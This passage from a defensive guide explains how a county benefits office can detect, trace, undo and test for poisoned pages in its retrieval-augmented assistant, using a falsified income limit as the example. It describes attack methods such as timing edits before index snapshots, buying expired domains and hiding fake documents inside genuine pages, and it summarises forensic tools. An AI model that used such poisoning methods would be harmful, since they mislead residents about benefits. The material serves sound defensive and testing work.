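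The 2% rate is an assumption. Patil reports no false alarms for RAGShield, but tested it on 100 general passages that contained no government figures, so the program had nothing to compare. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary benefits pages could be much higher. For example, when the program can't find an exact match, it compares figures with the same subject and unit, so it might treat the limits for one-person and two-person households as contradictory.

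The Wikipedia test by Semnani and colleagues gives a more realistic figure. Their program wrongly flagged 21 of the 677 facts in which people found no contradiction, or 3.1%. The table shows how different rates would affect the county, if the detector still caught 95% of false edits:

| Good edits wrongly flagged | False alarms a week | Checking time a week | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
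| 0.5% | 1 | 15 minutes | 1 in 22 |
| 2% | 4 | 1 hour | 1 in 85 |
| 3.1% | 6 | 1.5 hours | 1 in 131 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 hours | 1 in 422 |

The Wikipedia rate applies to single facts, but an edit may contain several. If an edit had ten facts and each had an independent 3.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 27%, and the county would get about 54 false alarms a week. The detector should therefore check only the facts that an edit changes, which will usually be far fewer than ten.

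The checking system should also record which alarms staff have already resolved. Without this record, rechecking all 4,000 documents every night with a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 80 false alarms a day, which would take 20 hours to check. A resolved alarm should stay closed until the page or its source changes.

Some alarms will reveal honest mistakes. *RAGStress* (2026), a test of how assistants handle deteriorating documents, includes mistyped figures, scanning errors and old values that remained after a policy change. Staff can respond to an error before deciding whether it was deliberate, but they should keep the log and the false version in case the change was an attack.

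## Withdrawing a false version and correcting its effects

Suppose a daily test question shows that the assistant has been wrongly giving the income limit as $1,300 for nine days. Correcting the page is only one of eight steps. The office should first stop the false answers, then save the evidence before repairing anything.

| Step | What the office does | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
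| 1. Stop retrieval | Takes the false version off the manifest | Residents keep getting the false answer during the investigation |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copies the page, its chunks and the logs | The repair overwrites what the assistant read |
| 3. Restore the page | Publishes the last approved version, after checking it against its source | Residents get no answer, or last year's |
| 4. Rebuild derived copies | Replaces everything made from the false version | Old copies keep supplying $1,300 |
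| 5. Find related edits | Checks whatever else the same account changed | Another false figure stays in use |
| 6. Identify affected answers | Lists the answers that relied on the false version | Nobody knows whom to contact |
| 7. Tell people | Gives residents and caseworkers the right limit | Eligible people never apply |
| 8. Close the route | Removes the access or fixes the check that failed | The same thing happens again |

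An office that filters retrieved chunks against its manifest can finish the first step in seconds. An office without a filter can have the software refer all questions about the limit to a caseworker. Staff don't need to be certain that the page is wrong before they act, because if it turns out to be correct, about 20 residents a day will have called the office unnecessarily.

If an intruder may still have access, the office should also immediately suspend the account and revoke any signing key the account can use. The permanent repair in step 8 has to wait until staff know how the change got in.

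The last approved version may itself contain a false limit or last year's limit, so someone should compare it with the memorandum before the office signs it again.

### Tracing an answer to its text

The office may start with only a resident's complaint that the assistant told her she earned too much, without knowing which of the 28,000 chunks led to that answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a log that makes the search much easier. For each question, it records the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, the exact text that went into the prompt, the full prompt and the answer.

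The exact text matters because someone may have changed the page or the index since. If the log also includes each chunk's document version, staff can find the source in the manifest and check the figure, often without special software.

A log records which passages the model received, but not which one it relied on. Cui and Liu's program, RAGCharacter, looks for that passage by hiding text and asking the question again. It first hides the wrong answer's words in the highest-ranked passage that contains them. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the program hides up to five whole passages, one at a time. It picks the passage that made the most difference and repeats the test on its sentences, then on shorter phrases. Finally, it halves the phrase with the largest effect up to six times, stopping at four characters.

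In the county, this could lead staff to the characters "$1,300." The program only needs to query the model, so it also works with commercial models whose inner workings are secret. Hiding a *correct* figure would change the answer too, so the test can show where an answer came from, but a person still has to check whether the text is true.

### Tracing without a complete log

Other programs search the corpus again. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, which starts from a user's question and the wrong answer the user reported. It retrieves the five closest passages and asks a language model whether each one is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside every passage that gets a "yes" and retrieves replacements until it has five that got a "no."

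RAGForensics labels passages as planted or harmless without ranking them. Across three attacks and three public collections, it labelled 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless passages and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones.

Much the same team then found a serious weakness in RAGForensics, reported in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). In tests on two collections, it missed 54% to 87% of planted texts meant to make the assistant refuse to answer, such as one telling the model to reply only that it can't provide false information. In one example, the judging model classified the planted text as merely restating the question.

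Their newer program, RAGOrigin, takes the same question and wrong answer but ranks the passages. It works through the search results in groups of five and has the assistant's model answer from each group. It stops once half of the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. Each passage in those groups then gets a score:

responsibility = (S + Q + A) / 3

S is the passage's similarity to the question. Q measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and A measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The program puts all three on a common scale so that none dominates the average. It then splits the passages into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and labels the high-scoring ones as poisoned.

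In the main tests, RAGOrigin missed almost none of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the harmless ones. Tracing each wrong answer took about two seconds on a powerful server. The method also worked when the simulated attacker had deleted every text containing the right answer, which is close to the county's situation. But those tests normally used five planted texts per question, while the county has one altered page.

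Splitting the passages into two groups nearly always produces a high-scoring group, even if all the passages are true and the model made the mistake by itself. The researchers therefore suggest asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents probably aren't the cause. This check recognised 97% of the errors that didn't come from poisoning.

Both programs also depend on accurate error reports. If somebody reported the correct answer, $1,500, as wrong, the program would identify the true income page as the source of the error. RAGOrigin acknowledges this danger and recommends that a person verify reports. The county shouldn't let a tracing program withdraw pages automatically.

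### Tracing through influential words

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that uses the question and the retrieved passages but needs no report of a wrong answer. It calculates how strongly each token in the passages affects the model's tendency to begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't normally provide for commercial models.

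TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, after excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question. It looks for words or phrases that recur across passages, then repeats the influence calculation with each one as the target. If influential tokens recur again, TRACE raises an alarm and lists them. The listed tokens often include the attacker's answer, but TRACE doesn't rank the passages.

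With balanced settings, TRACE caught 88% of attacks on average across three small models and wrongly flagged 13% of clean sets of passages. If the county ran it on all 2,000 daily questions, it would raise about 260 false alarms a day. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets in which at least three clean passages supported the right answer, because TRACE can't distinguish agreement among clean passages from agreement among planted ones.

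| Program | What it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Question, reported answer and a model to query | A yes or no for each passage | Misses many texts that cause refusals |
| RAGOrigin | The same, plus a small open model | A score for each passage, then two groups | Usually accuses something, even if every passage is true |
| TRACE | Question, retrieved passages and access to the model's internals | An alarm and a list of suspicious words | Depends on several passages repeating the false answer |

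TRACE is poorly suited to the income page. With the balanced settings, a phrase has to recur in at least four of the five passages, and only one county page says $1,300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated it for cases with only one poisoned document. RAGForensics should work better because it judges each passage separately, though its published tests used at least five planted texts per question. Any tracing program also has to search the preserved copy of the index, because the repaired one no longer contains the false text.

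### Why deleting the source is not enough

The assistant reads derived copies, which can survive after the office deletes or corrects the original. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination") (Eric, 2026), a developer's article on a Taiwanese technology site, demonstrates this with a made-up refund policy that allowed 30 days for a refund in the approved version and 180 in an unreviewed one.

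Eric ran five queries in each of four situations. After he withdrew the false version from the list of valid sources, all five queries still retrieved it and passed it to the model. Once he rebuilt the searchable copy, none did. The demonstration was small and used one document and simple word matching, with no vector database. The searchable copy changed only when he rebuilt it, so the result followed from the design. It doesn't show how often real systems go wrong, but Eric lists plausible causes of the same problem, including failed rebuilds, blocked queues and saved answers that take a long time to expire.

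Yingyan He's building-regulation test gives stronger evidence that leftover copies reach answers, because its knowledge graph kept supplying text from an amendment that wasn't on the manifest. A withdrawn page left in the graph would pose the same problem.

Some databases also mark an embedding as deleted without erasing it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on protecting these systems, cites a finding that such embeddings stay in a common type of index until somebody rebuilds it. An attacker with access to the stored embeddings could recover some of the original text. This finding concerns privacy and doesn't show that deleted passages reach users' answers, but it is another reason to rebuild the index.

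The office therefore needs a list of every place the false figure could have gone:

| Copy | How to correct it |
|---|---|
| Chunks, embeddings and keyword index | Build new ones from approved text, then switch the assistant over |
| Saved answers | Delete every answer that relied on the false version |
| Summaries and graph descriptions | Generate them again from the approved documents |
| An outside company's index | Ask the company to delete the false version, then test its assistant |
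| AI agents' memories | Search for the false figure and delete it |
| Documents that staff wrote from the assistant's answers | Search for the false figure and alert the owners |
| Backups | Mark the false version so that nobody restores it |

Staff should then search the new index for the withdrawn version's identifier and ask the assistant about an income of $1,499. They should ask once in the wording of an earlier question, which may bring up a saved answer, and once in new wording, which is more likely to make the assistant search the index.

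### How many answers were affected

The number of affected answers depends on how long the assistant could retrieve the false text:

affected answers = questions per day × days the false text was available

At 20 questions a day, nine days produce 180 affected answers. If the office then corrects the page but leaves a stale index in use for five more days, the total is 280:

20 × (9 + 5) = 280

More than a third of those answers would come after staff thought they had fixed the problem. The count should start when the false text reached the assistant and end when the last copy stopped supplying it. These times may not match the dates in the page's editing history.

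If one in ten of the 280 answers went to someone whose income was between the false limit and the true one, the assistant would have wrongly turned away 28 people. The office doesn't know the real share, and some residents may have asked more than once or passed the answer on to others.

If the log records document versions, staff can list every answer for which the assistant retrieved the false version. The list will include some answers that didn't rely on it, but that is better than missing people who were given false information.

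Without those records, the office can rerun old questions on the preserved index and on the repaired one, then compare the decisions. Fourteen days of questions come to 28,000, so staff would probably start with those that mention income or eligibility. The results will be approximate, because a model can answer the same question differently on another day. If the office kept no questions, it can only estimate from normal traffic how many decisions were affected.

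### Finding the other edits

Somebody who changed the income limit may have changed other figures too. Staff should list everything the account has done since its owner was last known to control it, including reversed edits. They should then compare each changed fact with its original source, starting with pages on eligibility, payment amounts and deadlines.

A service account may have loaded thousands of chunks, so staff can compare the chunks' hashes with the manifest and examine any that don't match. They should also check any documents, summaries or memories that an AI agent produced from the false page.

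The account's owner may be a victim of theft or may have typed the wrong digit, so the office should ask what happened before accusing anyone.

### Telling the people who relied on it

Caseworkers should hear about the correction first, because they may still be repeating the wrong limit. They also need to reopen any application they refused because of it.

The office can contact residents who signed in or left an address, starting with those whose questions mention an income in the affected range. For anonymous users, it can put a notice in the assistant, on the income page and in its offices. The notice should give the dates, the wrong limit and the right one, and explain how to apply and whether a late application can count from an earlier date. A notice that says only "We have updated our income information" would be too vague for anyone to act on.

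An organisation can be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages. The airline's chatbot had told him he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Under the policy on the airline's own page, which the chatbot linked to, passengers couldn't claim the fare after travel.

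Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

The Air Canada case involved a chatbot that contradicted a correct page, whereas the county's assistant would accurately repeat a falsified one. The decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and claims against American public bodies follow different rules. Still, because the finding depended partly on reasonable care, records of who checked the page and how quickly the office corrected it could help in a dispute.

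### Closing the route

The permanent repair depends on how the false figure got in. If an intruder used a stolen password, the office should change it and end every open session. If the editor's access came from an inherited group, the office should remove the group. If someone used an engineer's database key, the office should replace the key, including any copies in shared scripts. If an approver signed the page without opening the memorandum, the office needs to fix its review procedure, because new passwords wouldn't prevent another mistake.

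If the logs don't show which route somebody took to make the change, the office should replace every password and key that could have been used. For the income page, those are the credentials of all 14 effective writers and of the service accounts they control.

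## Testing whether the controls work

The office can test these controls by planting false edits and recording which controls catch them. A manager or auditor can't judge the controls from written policies, which describe only what the office intended. A year without alarms isn't good evidence either, since it could mean that nobody made a false edit or that nobody noticed one.

### Building a copy to test on

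The test needs a copy of the whole system, including the source documents, index, manifest, checking programs and assistant. The copy should have the same settings as the live system, or the results will apply only to the copy. Residents must not be able to access it.

The copy also needs its own accounts and signing keys. If an approver signed a false test page with her real key, somebody could later move that page into the live corpus, where the signature would be valid.

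Human reviewers are harder to test this way because they would know that every draft in the copy was part of a test. The supervisor can instead mix planted drafts into the ordinary review queue and give the publishing program a list of their hashes. If a reviewer accepts a planted draft, the program sends it to the copy instead of the live site. The supervisor should try this with a harmless draft first. Only she should be able to edit the list, since anyone who added a legitimate page's hash could block that page from being published. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

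### Choosing the edits

The office should plant edits where an error would do the most harm, such as on pages about eligibility, payment amounts and deadlines. Software should randomly pick which facts on those pages to change, because a supervisor may choose the ones she already expects the controls to catch.

Testers should try at least three kinds of edit through each write route. The first changes a number, such as $1,500 to $1,300. The second removes a negation, so that "gifts do not count as income" becomes "gifts count as income." The third restores an expired version, such as last year's income page with its old but genuine signature. With the eight routes in the inventory, these three edits make 24 combinations.

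Known attacks on training data suggest harder tests. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, and NSA, CISA, FBI and partners warn that somebody can plant a false edit just before a snapshot, leaving editors too little time to remove it. They cite an estimate that this method could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. If the county's index updates at midnight, the supervisor could change a page at 11:55 p.m. and restore it at 12:05 a.m. The page would look correct all the next day while the assistant repeated the false figure.

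The agencies also warn that somebody can buy an expired web domain and replace the pages that a dataset links to, in some cases for as little as $60. To test for this, the office can add its own small website to the crawl and replace a page after a reviewer has approved it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack that hides a false document inside a genuine one. The hidden text can have its own title, author and date, so the model treats it as a separate search result. To test for this, the supervisor could add an invented memorandum on income limits to the end of the parking page, which editors can change without a second person's approval. If the assistant then answers $1,300, the office will know that an edit to its lowest tier of pages can change an eligibility answer.

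### Recording what catches each edit

Before planting any test edits, the supervisor lists each one with its location, route and hash, and sends the auditor a hash of the whole list. The auditor will then notice if she later removes an edit that the controls failed to catch.

She first plants each edit with all the controls off and asks the assistant about it. Some edits won't change the answer even then, so they can't show whether the controls prevent false answers. Liu and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where an attack tried to recover clinical notes from stored embeddings. It scored only 0.009 against an unprotected system, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a low score with a defence in place would show only that the attack was weak.

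The supervisor then turns the controls on and plants the edits again. When a reviewer catches one, she should send the same edit past the reviewer, because otherwise the later controls never get a test. The log might look like this, with invented results:

| Planted edit | Route | First control to catch it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit changed to $1,300 | Editing screen | Reviewer who opened the memorandum | 3 hours |
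| Last year's income page | Manual upload | Admission check | Under a minute |
| "Not" removed from the rule on gifts | Vector database | Hash comparison | 8 minutes |
| Income limit changed to $1,300 | Editing screen, review skipped | Daily test question | 14 hours |
| "Not" removed from the rule on gifts | Editing screen, review skipped | None | Not caught in 30 days |

In the last two rows, the supervisor approved the false page with a test key to find out what happens when review fails. The final row is the most useful because it shows that the daily test questions covered figures but not the rule on gifts. The office should add a question about gifts.

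An edit counts as caught only if a person or program stopped or withdrew it, not if it only set off an alarm that nobody read. The supervisor should also plant some harmless edits, since a reviewer who rejected every edit would catch all the false ones.

Afterwards, she deletes the copy and its keys. She then searches the live index, saved answers, AI agents' memories and backups for every hash and false statement on her list. A colleague who did not plant the edits should repeat the search.

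### How many edits to plant

Suppose the controls catch every one of *n* randomly chosen edits. At 95% confidence, the lowest detection rate that this result supports is:

lowest supported rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If the controls catch all 59 false edits in a test, we can be 95% confident that they detect at least 95% of such edits. Controls with a detection rate of exactly 95% would catch all 59 only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), and worse controls would do so less often. Catching all of ten edits supports a detection rate of only 74% at the same confidence level, because controls that miss about a quarter of false edits would still catch ten in a row about one time in 20.

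| Edits planted | Supported rate if all are caught | Supported rate if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

If an office misses one planted edit, it needs to have planted 93 in total to support a claim that it catches 95% of them. It should choose the number before the test, because otherwise it could keep planting edits until the result looked good. Reviewers missed many errors in published tests, so an office that relies only on human review is likely to miss some edits. If the office changes a control after a miss, it has to start the count again.

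The result applies only to the kinds of edits tested. If all 59 edits were changed numbers submitted through the editing screen, the test provides no evidence about dropped negations or changes to the vector database. If an office divided the 59 edits among the three kinds, it would have about 20 of each, and catching all 20 of one kind would support only the claim that the controls catch at least 86% of such edits.

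Planting 59 edits in each of the 24 combinations would take 1,416 edits, which is more than most offices could manage and more than they need. A hash comparison treats every altered chunk the same way, so two or three edits will usually reveal a route it doesn't cover. The office should save the larger samples for reviewers and programs that interpret text, because their performance varies from page to page.

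The calculation also assumes that each result is independent. If a reviewer finds one planted edit on Friday morning, she will probably check more carefully for the rest of the day, so the supervisor should spread the edits out. At two a week, 59 edits would take about 30 weeks. Even then, about one eligibility draft in 11 would be false, compared with the one in 1,000 assumed for ordinary edits. Reviewers may therefore be more alert than usual, and the measured detection rate may be too high.

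### An attacker who studies the controls

If the controls miss 5% of possible edits, they will miss about one honest mistake in 20, but an attacker who works out which edits get through can use one every time. Patil's program, for example, caught every altered tax figure in its main test but none of those written in words. If the county's 59 planted edits had all used digits, a perfect score would not have revealed that weakness.

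Finding the right page to attack is easy. MITRE notes that attackers can identify an assistant's sources from public documentation or by questioning it. The county's assistant links to the income page in its answers, so an attacker can find that page by asking one question. The office shouldn't remove the links, because residents need them.

Published research has the same gap. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of defences for systems that retrieve documents, and found that most used attackers who didn't adapt to the defence. In their own test, a filter stopped a model from copying passages of 20 tokens word for word, but an attacker who could adapt over three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. That test concerned private information, but a defence that blocks every false document in a fixed attack could also fail against an attacker who adapts.

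The office should therefore also ask two or three people to defeat the controls on the copy. It could give them full documentation, an ordinary editor's account and two weeks to make the assistant answer $1,300 without setting off an alarm. The office can fix any weaknesses they find, but if they find none in two weeks, that doesn't prove nobody else could. Respan (2026), a company that sells this kind of testing, makes a similar point about strong scores and advises labelling anything the test did not reach as untested.

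### Six figures to report together

A report on the controls should give six figures, with counts as well as percentages. The results here are invented:

| Figure | Result | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 59 planted edits changed an answer, compared with 55 with the controls off | It falls if the assistant refuses more questions |
| Refusal rate | 4% of ordinary questions | A low rate is also what an assistant that confidently repeats false pages would have |
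| Clean accuracy | 94% | Equally accurate systems can differ greatly under attack |
| Time to detection | Half within 10 minutes, the slowest after 6 days, one never | An average leaves out edits that nobody found |
| Effective writers of the income page | 14 | An incomplete inventory makes the number smaller |
| Index entries matching an approved version | 27,999 of 28,000 | The remaining entry may be the income page |

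Test reports should give the attack success rate together with the refusal rates for attacked and ordinary questions. In He's test on building regulations, the defences with no successful attacks also refused most questions.

As with the daily test questions, the people measuring clean accuracy should take the right answers from the outside register.

Averages are especially misleading for time to detection because they leave out edits that were never caught. If the controls caught 50 edits in an hour each and never caught nine others, the average would still be one hour. The office should report the share of all 59 edits caught within a day, a week and a month, and how long it took to withdraw each false version.

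The number of effective writers may fall because the office removed an unnecessary group or because staff forgot to count a contractor's account. The auditor can test the inventory by picking a few chunks from the index and tracing them back to everyone who could have changed them.

The auditor should also check a random sample of eligibility facts against their original sources, because the approved text can be wrong even if the index matches the manifest exactly.

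### What outside guidance covers

An auditor may also want to compare the controls with outside guidance. MITRE's catalogue and the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners are advisory. So is OWASP's (2026) latest list of the ten main security risks for applications built on large language models, published in August. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is law, but it doesn't apply yet.

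| Text | Force | On documents an assistant retrieves | On training data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Advice | General advice on sources, hashes and a signed record of changes | Signatures, and most of the advice on poisoning |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Advice | Poisoned search results and weaknesses in vector databases | Tampering with fine-tuning |
| MITRE's catalogue | Advice | An entry on RAG poisoning, and checks on retrieved text | Removing poisoned training data |
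| Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | A general duty to resist tampering | Data poisoning |

The joint guidance covers data used to "train & operate" AI systems but never mentions retrieval. Its advice to use authoritative sources and check hashes fits a retrieval corpus. However, it recommends signatures only for datasets used in training and other "processes that affect model parameters." Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters, so an office could follow that recommendation and leave its corpus unsigned. Signing the corpus is still worthwhile for the reasons given earlier.

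One of the agencies' warning signs would not work well for the income page. The agencies suggest that a gradual fall in performance usually comes from ordinary changes in the data, while an abrupt fall more likely comes from an attack. But even if the assistant answered every question about the income limit wrongly, its overall accuracy would fall by just one percentage point, so the office has to monitor important facts individually.

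OWASP's 2026 list deals with retrieval more directly. According to Respan, the entry on data and model poisoning covers data at any stage, including retrieval. The entry on vectors and embeddings covers attacks that succeed even when the retrieved text contains no hidden instructions, which would include a false figure. SC Media's summary, written in partnership with OWASP, also lists poisoned search results under that entry. The previous version of that entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, names insiders and unverified data providers as possible sources of poisoned data and recommends detailed access controls on the database.

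Auditors should check which edition of the OWASP list a report uses, because the numbering has changed. "LLM08" meant vectors and embeddings in 2025 but means the exposure of hidden instructions in 2026. OWASP has no power to enforce its list, so an auditor can learn very little from "OWASP compliant" unless the report describes the tests.

MITRE's entry on RAG poisoning describes an attacker who places false or misleading content where the system will index it. MITRE labels the technique "Demonstrated," one step below "Realized." It recommends checking retrieved documents for untrusted sources before they reach the model, much as the manifest filter does. It also suggests telling models to treat retrieved content as untrusted data, not as an authoritative source. That is sensible protection against hidden instructions, but a benefits assistant needs to rely on retrieved pages for facts such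 as the income limit. The county should tell its model to ignore any instructions in a page and use software to confirm that the page is approved.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It uses "data poisoning" to mean manipulating training data, so the term doesn't cover retrieved documents. But the article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. This requirement could well cover an intruder who edits the income page. It fits a dishonest approver less well, because she is neither unauthorised nor a third party.

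The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

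The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A benefits assistant that tells a resident whether she qualifies is closer to that description than one that only explains the income limit, which may fall outside it. The Act wouldn't bind an American county serving its own residents, but a similar office in the EU should get legal advice on this well before December 2027.
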